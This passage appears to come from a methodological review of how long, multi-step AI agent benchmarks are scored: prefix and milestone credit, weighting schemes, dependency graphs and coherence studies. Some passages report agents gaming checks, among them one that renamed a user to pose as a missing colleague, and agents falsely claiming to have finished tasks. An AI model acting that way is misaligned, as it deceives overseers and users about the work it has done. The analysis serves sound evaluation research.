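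Late weights have the opposite effect if the series ends with easy work. In the delivery-robot simulation described earlier, 73% of robots completed the outdoor route when it came first, and 20.5% of those that started indoors got out of the building. Suppose every robot attempted both stages and each stage had the same success rate in either order. With linear weights, the score would be 0.38 with the easier outdoor stage first and 0.56 with it last.

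An evaluator can separate the effect of position from that of difficulty by varying the order of the subtasks between runs, if the job allows it. If the order is fixed, the evaluator can run each subtask on its own from a clean state and compare the results with the full run, as *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes. A decline that also appears in the separate runs comes from the difficulty of the subtasks.

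### Weights that favour the start

Some benchmarks weight the other end of the series. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *OpenBench*, simulate a robot that delivers parcels to front doors in a residential area. Their long-term success rate gives delivery *i* the weight

*c*ᵢ = *r*^(*i*−1) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*^*n*), with *r* = 0.9,

so each delivery counts 10% less than the one before. Over five deliveries the weights run from 24.4% for the first down to 16.0% for the last. Wang and colleagues reason that an early failure can disrupt later deliveries, for instance by making the robot miss its deadlines.

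They report scores of 75.58% in a medium-sized neighbourhood and 83.98% in a large one, and state that the robot completed three of five deliveries in each. Those figures can't all be right, because three successes would earn at most 66.2%. The scores match four successes exactly, with only the first delivery missed in the medium neighbourhood and only the last in the large one. (The printed formula also divides by the number of deliveries a second time, which would cap every score at 20%, so the reported results cannot have used it as printed.)

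| Run | Likely outcome vector | Decaying weights | Uniform | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium neighbourhood | 01111 | 75.58% | 80% | 93% |
| Large neighbourhood | 11110 | 83.98% | 80% | 67% |

Which run looks better depends only on whether early or late deliveries get more weight. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both start from the premise that early work affects later work but draw opposite conclusions, neither of which follows. If the robot continues after a failure and misses later deliveries as a result, those misses already lower a uniform score. Extra weight on the first delivery counts that damage again. It also penalises a missed first delivery just as much when the other four succeed, as they apparently did in the medium neighbourhood.

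A better reason to favour the start is that the user may not stay to the end. Nukrai and colleagues point out that someone who gets a poor result may abandon the application, in which case the later requests never arrive. They score each request between 0 and 1 and imagine a user who leaves as soon as a request falls below some level of tolerance. Since users differ, they average over all levels from 0 to 1. The result, which they call the Grade, works out as

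Grade = (1/*R*) Σ *a*ᵣ*m*ᵣ,

where *R* is the number of requests, *a*ᵣ is the score on request *r*, and *m*ᵣ is the lowest score on any earlier request (1 for the first). Each request is weighted by the share of tolerance levels at which the user would still be there. The weights can only fall as the series goes on, and the agent's own results determine how fast.

If every request either passes or fails, the Grade equals prefix completion, so agent B gets 0.20. If B had got its third request half right, its Grade would rise to 0.60, while its score with linear weights would rise only from 0.95 to 0.97. The best models in the study, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, had Grades of 0.69 and 0.68. Nukrai and colleagues had the agents attempt all ten requests regardless of the results and worked out afterwards where each imagined user would have left, so a late-weighted score could be computed from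 the same runs.

The choice between the two depends on who is waiting for the work. A customer trying out an app builder may well leave after a bad third request. A company that has scheduled an agent to process invoices overnight will get all the results in the morning and can still use the rest if an early one failed.

### Arbitrary weights and their cost

Evaluators who agree on which end to favour still have little to guide them on how strongly to favour it. The argument for maintainable code gives no reason to set γ to 1.2 rather than 1.5, yet that choice decides which agent wins in the invented example above. A formula's effect can also be hard to see from its description. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents that do AI research, records the best result so far at 20 checkpoints and gives equal weight to an early, a middle and a late stage. But the early and middle stages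 have five checkpoints each and the late stage has ten, so each of the first ten checkpoints counts twice as much as each of the last ten. Rewarding early progress may suit this score, which is meant to capture how well the agent framed the problem. The score also handles runs that end early, by carrying their best result forward.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, starts from research suggesting that early turns shape people's impressions the most. It gives each of the first two turns a weight of 0.10 and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the others. In a ten-turn conversation, all the weights are therefore equal. In a conversation that ends after five turns, the last three get about 0.27 each, so each early turn counts for less than each later one.

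Unequal weights also make a score less precise, because it depends mainly on a few outcomes. The effective sample size, (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ², is the number of equally weighted subtasks that would give the same precision, if outcomes are independent and equally variable. For linear weights over ten positions it is 55²/385 = 7.9, so an evaluator would need about 27% more runs to match the precision of a uniform score. The table compares several schemes over 20 positions.

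| Weights | Share of first five | Share of last five | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 20 |
| Linear | 7% | 43% | 15.4 |
| Geometric, γ = 1.2 | 4% | 61% | 10.4 |
| Geometric, γ = 1.5 | 0.2% | 87% | 5.0 |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 33% | 17% | 18.0 |
| Decaying by 10% per position, as in *OpenBench* | 47% | 10% | 14.9 |

With γ = 1.2, the last five positions carry 61% of the weight, and the evaluator needs nearly twice as many runs as with uniform weights. A longer series barely helps, because the effective sample size for geometric weights can never exceed (γ + 1)/(γ − 1), which is 11 for γ = 1.2 and 3 for γ = 2. These figures don't apply directly to EvoScore, because successive states of one codebase are far from independent, and 20 of them hold much less information than 20 separate subtasks.

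Heavy late weights also reduce the penalty for neglecting early subtasks. With linear weights over ten subtasks, an agent that skips the first three and passes the rest scores 0.89, nearly the same as the 0.90 that uniform weights would give an agent that fails only the tenth.

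## The case for crediting every milestone

If an agent gets a customer's address wrong but then takes her payment correctly, her bill is still paid. A prefix score gives no credit for the payment because it follows a failure, and under a position-weighted score the credit depends on when the agent took it. Milestone credit gives a share of the score for each intermediate goal reached, whatever happened before it. Supporters argue that useful work deserves credit wherever it occurs, and that milestone scores can still distinguish agents when almost none finish the task.

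### Progress rates and completion bonuses

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, scored language-model agents by a progress rate. The task "put a clean egg in the microwave" has four subgoals: open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Each is worth 25%. The progress rate after step *t* is

*r*ₜ = max over *i* ≤ *t* of (1/*K*) Σ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ),

where *K* is the number of subgoals, *s*ᵢ is the state after step *i*, and *f* is 1 if that state matches subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, the rate can never fall.

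Two weak models, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Four of the paper's authors also rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with those scores on every task. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people who helped design a benchmark probably think about progress in much the same terms as its scoring rules.

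Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 office tasks. Each task has checkpoints, and the more important ones are worth more points. The partial score is

*S* = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. If every subtask is worth one point, agents B and D score 0.45, and A and C score 0.30. Passing the last subtask would have added 0.55 to D's score, and 0.50 of that is the bonus for finishing.

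The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. Without the bonus, it earned an average of about 48% of the available points across all tasks, but only about 26% on the tasks it did not complete, so its typical unfinished run was far from done.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticises these checkpoints as too coarse. Tasks often had fewer than three, so the score could not show whether an agent had failed to find the data, calculate the result or deliver it. The wealth-management benchmark uses three to five per task.

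### Three partial scores for one slide deck

Even with an agreed list of checks, there are several ways to turn it into a partial score. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, present KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has about six checkpoints, and each checkpoint consists of several smaller checks, for an average of 24.6 per task. The paper reports three partial scores:

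- The checkpoint score is the share of checkpoints in which every check passes.
- The averaged fraction is the share of checks passed within each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
- The step fraction is the share of all checks passed.

One task, to make a presentation on the history of video games, has four checkpoints: the title slide (6 checks), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the pictures on the content slides (4). Suppose one agent gets all the text right but leaves out the pictures, while another makes one mistake at each checkpoint.

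| Run | Checks passed | Checkpoint score | Averaged fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 6/6, 8/8, 4/4, 0/4 | 75% | 75% | 82% |
| One mistake in each part | 5/6, 7/8, 3/4, 3/4 | 0% | 80% | 82% |

Both decks pass 18 of the 22 checks. The first gets a much higher checkpoint score, while the second gets a slightly higher averaged fraction. A teacher might prefer either, depending on whether it is quicker to find five pictures or to find four scattered mistakes.

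The differences are just as large in the reported results.

| System | Complete success | Checkpoint score | Averaged fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet (with Claude Opus 4.7) | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5, text and screenshots | 0% | 21.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0% | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
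| Claude Opus 4.7, text and screenshots | 0% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |

Comet's result is 3% or 70% depending on the score used, and the last two systems also swap places. Gill and colleagues call the step fraction the loosest of the three, but it is lower than the averaged fraction for all seven systems they tested. The step fraction gives more weight to checkpoints with many checks, so the agents must have done worse on those.

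High partial scores did not always mean useful work. One of Comet's slide decks had an averaged fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, but Gill and colleagues judged it unusable because its layout was so messy. Its checkpoint score was only 14%, so the strictest partial score best reflected that judgment in this case.

However, complete success is more vulnerable to wrong verdicts. An expert who reviewed 100 of the automatic verdicts agreed with 82 of them. If 5% of checks wrongly failed, independently of each other, flawless work with 25 checks would pass all of them only 28% of the time, but its expected step fraction would still be 95%.

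### Near misses on long terminal tasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. The reward is a weighted mean of subtask scores,

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

Each *r*ₖ lies between 0 and 1, so a subtask can earn partial credit, such as the share of game levels won. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal can carry more. An agent that passes four subtasks and fails the fifth, the final goal, scores 0.80 with equal weights, but 0.50 if the final goal counts four times as much as each of the others.

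The benchmark counts a task as passed at *R* ≥ 0.95 and also reports how many tasks reach exactly 1. Grok 4.5 was the best model, with 13 tasks at the lower threshold and nine at the higher one. Across all 17 models, the pass rate fell from 6.4% to 3.2% when the threshold rose to 1, and ten models had no perfect run. Fifty runs passed at 0.95, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five of these near misses, the best at 0.94.

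Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, corrected faults in the original tasks, added 31 new ones and doubled the time limit.

| Version | Best model | Mean reward | Passed at 0.95 | Passed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (46 tasks, 90 minutes) | Grok 4.5 | 0.51 | 28.3% | 19.6% |
| 2.0 (77 tasks, 3 hours) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.69 | 48.1% | 42.9% |

In both versions, four of the best model's passes had less than a perfect score. Whether they should count depends on what was missing. A score of 0.95 could mean a badly named column or a calculation that fails on unusual data.

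In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and has to write its own version. Runs on these tasks averaged 0.221 when scored as pass or fail and 0.653 when scored on a six-stage scale of progress. The paper concludes that pass-or-fail scoring discards substantial progress. It certainly discards information, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the early stages are. Adding two easy stages would widen the gap without any change in what the agents did.

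The choice of tasks also affects which model scores higher. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.93 on the 30 new reconstruction tasks, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other 47 tasks, Sol averaged 0.57, slightly above Astra's 0.54.

### Tasks that branch

A plain milestone count does not account for whether one result depends on another, while a prefix score treats every subtask as dependent on all the earlier ones. Many tasks fall somewhere in between. *Mr.LHDR*, a benchmark of 102 research questions, offers a compromise. One question requires a system to identify a phone from a photo, trace the titanium in its frame to two aircraft, and follow one of those aircraft to a museum. If the system mistakes the phone for another brand, its later statements about the museum are unsupported.

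Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mr.LHDR*, drew up a graph for each question with arrows from each conclusion to those that depend on it. The credit for conclusion *j* is

*s*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ × Π *s*ₖ,

where *a*ⱼ is 1 if the answer states that conclusion correctly and 0 otherwise, and the product runs over its direct prerequisites. A conclusion without prerequisites simply gets *a*ⱼ. The score for a question is the average of the *s*ⱼ. *WebArena-Pro* applies the same rule to its website tasks.

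The customer's request can serve as a graph with five nodes:

1. Open her record (no prerequisite).
2. Update the address (needs 1).
3. Take the payment (needs 1).
4. Post a letter confirming the move (needs 2).
5. Post a receipt (needs 2 and 3).

Suppose the agent words both letters correctly and fails only the address update. Then *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = 0 and *s*₃ = 1 × 1 = 1. The confirmation gets *s*₄ = 1 × 0 = 0, and the receipt gets *s*₅ = 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The score is 2/5, or 40%. The table shows the result when each node in turn is the only one to fail its own check.

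| Failed node | Plain milestone credit | Dependency-aware score | Prefix completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Address | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 3. Payment | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 4. Confirmation | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 5. Receipt | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The dependency-aware score still credits the payment when the address is wrong, but prefix completion does not. It also doesn't depend on the order in which the evaluator lists independent steps. If the payment were listed before the address, prefix completion for a failed address would rise from 20% to 40%, while the dependency-aware score would stay at 40%.

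On a simple chain, where each node needs only the one before it, the credit for node *k* is *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ. These products add up to the prefix length, so the score equals prefix completion. If there are no arrows, the score equals the plain share of milestones completed. Agent B would therefore get 20% on a chain, 90% if its ten subtasks were independent, and 70% if only the two letters depended on the failed address.

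In *Mr.LHDR*, requiring correct prerequisites lowered most systems' scores by only a few points. GPT-5.5 went from 73.6% of conclusions correct to 70.3%, though Llama 4 Maverick fell from 46.7% to 37.8%. The graphs are close to chains, with an average of 12.1 conclusions and a depth of 10.4, so frequent early errors would have caused a much larger drop. Systems failed 48.8% of the conclusions in the first third of the graphs and 69.3% in the last third.

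The score covers only what a system writes in its answer. OpenAI's o3 gave the right final answer to 34.3% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 17.6%, but o3's dependency-aware score was 34.1%, compared with Sonnet's 61.5%. o3 may have scored lower partly because it showed less of its working. Guo and colleagues also caution that a correct conclusion may come from memory or a guess rather than from evidence the system found.

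### Ordered, unordered and furthest progress

*MOST* (2026) reports three kinds of progress for the same robot runs. Ordered progress is the share of required subtasks that the robot completes in the prescribed order, and unordered progress is the share it completes in any order. Furthest progress is the highest share of milestones that hold simultaneously at any point in the run.

The paper compares three robot policies on simulated household tasks that take several minutes. One has no memory, one stores past images, and the third, MOST, tracks the state of objects and its own progress. Each policy ran each task 30 times.

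| Task | Memory | Ordered | Furthest | Unordered | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack fruit | None | 14.2% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Pack fruit | Images | 34.2% | 38.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Pack fruit | Objects and progress | 58.8% | 61.8% | 83.0% | 10.0% |
| Prepare breakfast | None | 20.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Prepare breakfast | Images | 19.3% | 27.7% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Prepare breakfast | Objects and progress | 36.0% | 37.1% | 71.7% | 6.7% |
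| Clean up after a meal | None | 10.3% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 0% |
| Clean up after a meal | Images | 14.7% | 20.0% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Clean up after a meal | Objects and progress | 21.5% | 27.7% | 73.8% | 3.3% |

On the clean-up task, MOST leads the policy with image memory by 35 points on unordered progress but by only 7 on ordered progress. On the breakfast task, image memory raised unordered progress and lowered ordered progress by one point, though a difference that small means little over 30 runs.

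The clean-up instructions are to put food in the freezer, groceries on the counter, and a pan and sponge in the sink. The order doesn't matter to someone who wants a clean kitchen, so unordered progress seems the fairer measure of how much the robot did. But it may overstate how much was still done at the end. MOST completed 74% of the subtasks at some point, yet its furthest progress averaged 28%. One likely reason is that some completed subtasks were later undone.

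### Milestones taken from one solution

Milestones often come from the solution their author had in mind. *AgentBoard* edited about 5% of its problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals. If a kitchen had one egg in the fridge and another on the counter, an agent that opened the fridge and took the egg inside would get 50%, while one that picked up the egg on the counter would get 0%, even though both would be equally far along.

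The usual reply is to define milestones by results rather than by the route, as *OSWorld 2.0* and both versions of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* do. But some results, such as an email that has to suit the occasion, have no fixed form. *OSWorld 2.0* uses an AI judge for these, and the judge's scores make up 11.5% of the total. *OSWorld 2.0* tests a judge's instructions on correct results and similar-looking wrong ones before adopting them.

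Dependency graphs need the same care, because a system that reaches a conclusion by a valid route missing from the graph can lose credit for that conclusion and for everything that follows from it.

### Easy credit

If easy milestones account for much of the score, an agent can look capable without achieving much. In the egg task, opening the fridge counts as much as cleaning the egg. In *AgentBoard*'s online-shopping task, the progress rate measures how close the agent is to the requested purchase. Lemur-70b's progress rate was 71.8%, close to GPT-4's 76.5%, but it completed 11.6% of the purchases, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4.

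Evaluators can give harder or more important milestones more weight. In *TheAgentCompany*, someone who had not written the task reviewed the points for each checkpoint. Evaluators can also make the essential items mandatory, as *Bank-World* does, so that an agent earns nothing for easy items unless it also completes the mandatory ones.

Hidden checks help when agents can earn easy credit by tailoring their work to visible tests. In the original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, visible tests carry little weight, and most of the reward depends on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or added noise. A program that only prints the expected answers to the visible examples would therefore score poorly.

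A hidden check can still test for the wrong thing. In one *TheAgentCompany* run, an agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The agent would pass a check that tested only for a message to someone with that name. The evaluator would also have to verify the account's identity.

### Work that is later undone

*AgentBoard*'s progress rate keeps its highest value, so an agent that takes the egg out of the fridge and then drops it loses no credit. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that an agent cannot undo a completed milestone. This assumption is reasonable for a sent message, but not for a file the agent can overwrite.

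*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* recorded rewards every 30 minutes and found 65 runs whose final reward was more than 0.05 below their reward at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position. Gains were more common than losses, since 267 of the 693 runs in one comparison gained more than 0.05 after the first 30 minutes.

Checking only the final state suits a user who receives only the result. But it gives the same zero to an agent that solved the problem and then broke its solution as to one that never solved it. An engineer would also want to know the highest score each agent reached during the run, since the first agent may only need to save its work.

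Some milestones, such as reading a policy before acting on it, leave no trace in the final state, so the evaluator needs a record of the run to check them. *TheAgentCompany*'s checks can use the agent's browsing history and messages as well as its files.

*MOST* also has a measure that penalises lost progress. It squares the furthest progress and divides by the total distance that progress moved, up or down. A robot that climbs steadily to 0.75 scores 0.75. One that goes from 0 to 0.50, drops to 0.25 and reaches 0.75 has moved 1.25 in total, so it scores 0.75² / 1.25 = 0.45. The measure can be too harsh, since some reversals are part of a sensible plan. On a task of storing leftovers, MOST succeeded in 93% of runs but averaged only 56% on this measure.

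### What training on the score would teach

A score that is harmless in a report can cause trouble as a training reward, because the agent learns to do whatever raises it. Suppose a job has ten equal milestones. An agent can reach six for certain and then stop, or try a harder approach that completes all ten half the time and none otherwise.

| Reward | Play safe | Try to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Plain milestone credit | 0.60 | 0.50 |
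| *TheAgentCompany*'s formula | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Complete success | 0 | 0.50 |

Plain milestone credit would teach the agent never to finish. The bonus reverses that, which is right if six milestones are of little use on their own. If the customer could use those six, the safe approach would be better, and the bonus would teach the agent to risk her work.

Rewarding speed can encourage early stopping too. For tasks where the order of progress does not matter, Chong and colleagues divide the final progress by the number of turns the agent took to reach it. An agent that reaches one of four milestones in its first turn and no more after that scores 0.25, while one that reaches all four in five turns scores 0.20.

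Rewarding only complete success avoids these incentives, but an untrained agent may almost never receive a reward. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail 100 in a row about 90% of the time and learn nothing from them. Rewarding milestones lets it learn before it can complete the task. Researchers also use milestones to estimate success rates that are too low to measure directly.

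Checks also need to be harder to game when they are used for training. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* keeps its grader separate from the running agent and audits successful runs for access to hidden test data. Partial credit also rewards unsuccessful runs, so an audit during training would need to include them.

Agents may also learn to say they have finished when they have not. In the same benchmark, 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed, and GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes. The milestone score did not penalise these claims, and the system told the agent to continue. A customer would not have this system to correct the agent, so an accurate final report is a good candidate for a mandatory item.

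## Can the scores tell step errors from loss of coherence?

Suppose two agents each attempt many series of four equally hard steps, and both complete about 41% of the series. One, the constant agent, passes every step with probability 0.80. The other, the declining agent, passes the four steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.676. Outcomes are independent, and the evaluator restores a correct state after any failure, so both agents attempt every step. The constant agent makes ordinary step errors at a steady rate. The declining agent is better at a step taken in isolation but has weaker long-range coherence, because its success rate drops as its history grows.

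| Score | Constant agent | Declining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Expected prefix length | 2.36 | 2.77 |
| Uniform mean | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linearly weighted mean | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The two agents score almost the same on complete success and the uniform mean. The expected prefix is longer for the declining agent because its strong early steps delay the first failure, so using prefix length to measure coherence would favor the wrong agent. Comparing the linearly weighted mean with the uniform mean reveals the decline. The two means are equal for the constant agent, because its success rate is the same at every position, and differ by 0.05 for the declining agent.

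Comparing prefix length with complete success also gives a clue. An agent with the same success rate at every step would need a rate of about 0.86 to average 2.77 steps, and it would then complete 54% of the series, rather than the observed 41%.

### Hazard by position

The hazard shows the decline more directly. If *S*ₖ is the height of the survival curve at depth *k*, and *S*₀ = 1, the hazard at position *k* is

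*h*ₖ = 1 − *S*ₖ/*S*ₖ₋₁.

| Step | Constant agent: survival | Constant agent: hazard | Declining agent: survival | Declining agent: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 81% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 20% | 61% | 25% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% | 41% | 32% |

An evaluator who stops each run at the first failure can still calculate these hazards, but from fewer runs at each later step. Of 20 runs by the declining agent, about 12 would reach the fourth step.

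The average prefix length alone contains much less information. A mean of about two steps out of ten could come from an agent that has a two-thirds chance of passing each step, or from one that always passes the first two steps and always fails the third.

Even a clearly rising hazard has several possible causes. Later steps may simply be harder. An agent that continues from its own state may also carry forward an earlier mistake. If it saved the wrong address at step 2, the letter it sends at step 4 will go to that address, and it will look as though the agent forgot the right one. Restoring a correct state, as the software part of EvoArena does, repairs the database but not the agent's notes or conversation.

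### A hazard that falls because hard series drop out

The hazard can also fall when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose half of the series are so easy that the agent passes every step, and in the other half it passes each step with probability 0.5. Its success rate on the first step is 0.75. The runs that get past the first step include all the easy series but only half of the hard ones, so two thirds of them are easy. The success rate on the second step is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.83, so the hazard falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

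| Step | Easy series among runs still going | Observed success | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 89% | 94% | 6% |

The agent appears to improve from one step to the next only because the hard series drop out. This can hide a real loss of coherence. If the success rate on hard series fell from 0.5 at the first step to 0.3 at the second, the observed rate would still rise from 0.75 to 0.77.

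The effect disappears if the agent attempts every step from a restored state, because all the series then contribute at every position, and the success rate would be 75% throughout. The evaluator could also run each series many times and calculate its hazards separately.

This example contradicts an argument in the appendix of *Beyond pass@1* that positively correlated failures make complete success rarer than independent failures would. For two steps with the same average success rate *p*, the chance of passing both is *p*² plus the covariance of the two outcomes, so positive correlation makes complete success more common. Here *p*² is 0.5625, the covariance is 0.0625 and the chance of passing both steps is 0.625. If an agent completes fewer series than expected from its average first-step success rate, correlation alone can't be the reason, and its average success rate on later steps must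 have fallen.

### Equal steps and edited histories

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids most of these problems. Every step is the same operation, and the model has the dictionary and the words to add in its prompt, so it doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own.

The scoring also excludes errors carried over from earlier steps. If the model's last total was 40 instead of 50, and the next word is worth 5, 45 counts as a correct step. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs got longer.

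A survival curve alone would not have established this. Sinha and colleagues measure a model's horizon, the number of steps at which complete success drops to a chosen level *s*. With a constant success rate *p* per step, the horizon is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For *s* = 0.5, a constant success rate of 95.5% per turn would give a horizon of 15 turns. Qwen3-32B's horizon was no longer than that, which is consistent with a constant error rate. The researchers needed the accuracy at each turn to rule out a constant rate.

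The edited histories provide stronger evidence. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of inserted errors rose, and harder later turns can't explain the drop because the position and the operation were the same in every version. This supports a claim about loss of coherence and identifies errors in the history as one cause.

The effect of length without errors is a little less certain, because by turn 100 the running total is usually in the hundreds, which makes the addition slightly harder than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors.

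Sinha and colleagues also read the reasoning of the models unaffected by past errors, and found that these models did not refer back to earlier turns. Ignoring earlier turns works for a running total, where only the latest total matters, but not for an agent that has to remember a customer's earlier instruction. The inserted errors were also not the model's own mistakes, and the task repeats one action, whereas real agents choose among many.

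### The same milestones on correct and inherited code

In the milestone study by Deng and colleagues, agents did far worse on their own code than on restored code. The milestones were the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. It could come from the damaged code, the long history or both.

To find the cause, the researchers split the score into two parts. Recall is the share of the tests for new features that the agent made pass. Precision compares these fixes with the existing tests that fail:

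precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. A typical milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing. If an agent fixes all 17 and breaks 34 others, its recall is 100% and its precision is 18/52 = 35%. Its score is then 51%, even though it broke only about half a percent of the existing tests.

As the agents worked through the milestones, cumulative recall kept rising almost linearly while cumulative precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write code but failed to stop faults from accumulating.

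They also tracked individual tests through Claude Opus 4.6's runs. In later milestones, a growing share of failures came from faults the agent had introduced earlier or from tests that could no longer run. This is good evidence of inherited damage that an outcome vector alone could not have provided.

It doesn't rule out a loss of coherence as well, because a cumulative curve can hide a gradual decline. If recall fell steadily from 60% on the first milestone to 50% on the last, the curve would deviate from a straight line by at most about 2% of its final height. The agents' behaviour also changed over the series. In the middle, they took fewer turns than they did on the same milestones from a fresh start, probably because they already knew the code. Towards the end, some edited the same files over and over and others gave up early.

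### The same tasks alone and in one session

An evaluator can isolate the effect of a long history by restoring the code but keeping the conversation going. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 420 issues from 11 projects in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues. Agents worked through up to 40 issues in a row. Before each issue, the evaluator restored the project to the right version but kept the conversation and the agent's own files. The agents also attempted every issue separately in a fresh session.

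A second test used GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. It had 255 tasks in sequences of 4 to 20. Some tasks were searches, and the others changed something on the phone. Here the phone's state also carried over between tasks, so mistakes could damage later ones.

| Tasks | Model | Success alone | Success in sequence | Every attempt succeeds, alone | Every attempt succeeds, in sequence |
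|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Phone, search | GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 92.1% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| Phone, search | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% | 76.0% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
| Phone, changes | Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 80.2% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Phone, changes | GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 68.2% | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Phone, changes | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1% | 63.8% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
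| Software issues | Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Software issues | GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| Software issues | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

The three models did about equally well on the software issues when they attempted each one separately, but only DeepSeek clearly did worse in sequence, losing 6.1 ± 2.7 percentage points. The design supports a claim about coherence because each issue is tested both ways and the code starts out correct, so neither harder tasks nor damaged code can explain the loss.

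Together, the two software studies cover three of the four combinations of starting code and history.

| Starting code | Fresh history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Deng and colleagues, Froger and colleagues | Froger and colleagues |
| The agent's own | Neither | Deng and colleagues |

Both studies tested Opus 4.6. It scored no more than 38% on milestones when it built on its own code, but lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro when only its history carried over. This suggests that damaged code, more than a long history, caused the collapse in the milestone study. The comparison is rough because the studies score agents differently and the milestones are much larger than the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with reference solutions averaging 570 lines compared with 107. Giving the damaged code to a fresh agent would show how much of the loss comes from the code alone.

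A weaker model, Muse Glimmer-30B, lost far more in sequence, solving 45.8% of the software issues when given them separately and 25.6% in sequence. It did worse the further it got, almost stopped running tests and more often submitted no change. Froger and colleagues then trained it on phone tasks that followed a long existing session. Its score in sequence rose to 42.0%, while its score on separate issues rose only to 48.0%. The trained model also no longer did worse on later issues, although the issues and their order were the same, so the earlier decline can't have been mainly because later issues were harder. The result is also the best evidence that long-range coherence is a distinct ability, since training improved it with little change in performance on single tasks.

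A loss of coherence doesn't have to grow with position. On the phone tasks, Froger and colleagues found no clear relation between a task's place in the sequence and the change in its result, and agents put in less effort from the second task onwards. Suppose an agent's success rate drops from 0.80 on the first of ten tasks to 0.74 on all the others. Its uniform mean is 0.746 and its linearly weighted mean is 0.741, a gap of only 0.005. Comparing late positions with early ones would miss the loss, but running the same tasks separately would reveal it.

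*No Reset* doesn't show why history hurts. One possible reason is that agents rely on stale assumptions. Some agents wrote scripts that stopped after a fixed number of contacts, then reused them later when there were more contacts to fetch. Runs with such scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. The figures don't adjust for differences between the tasks, so the scripts may not account for the whole gap.

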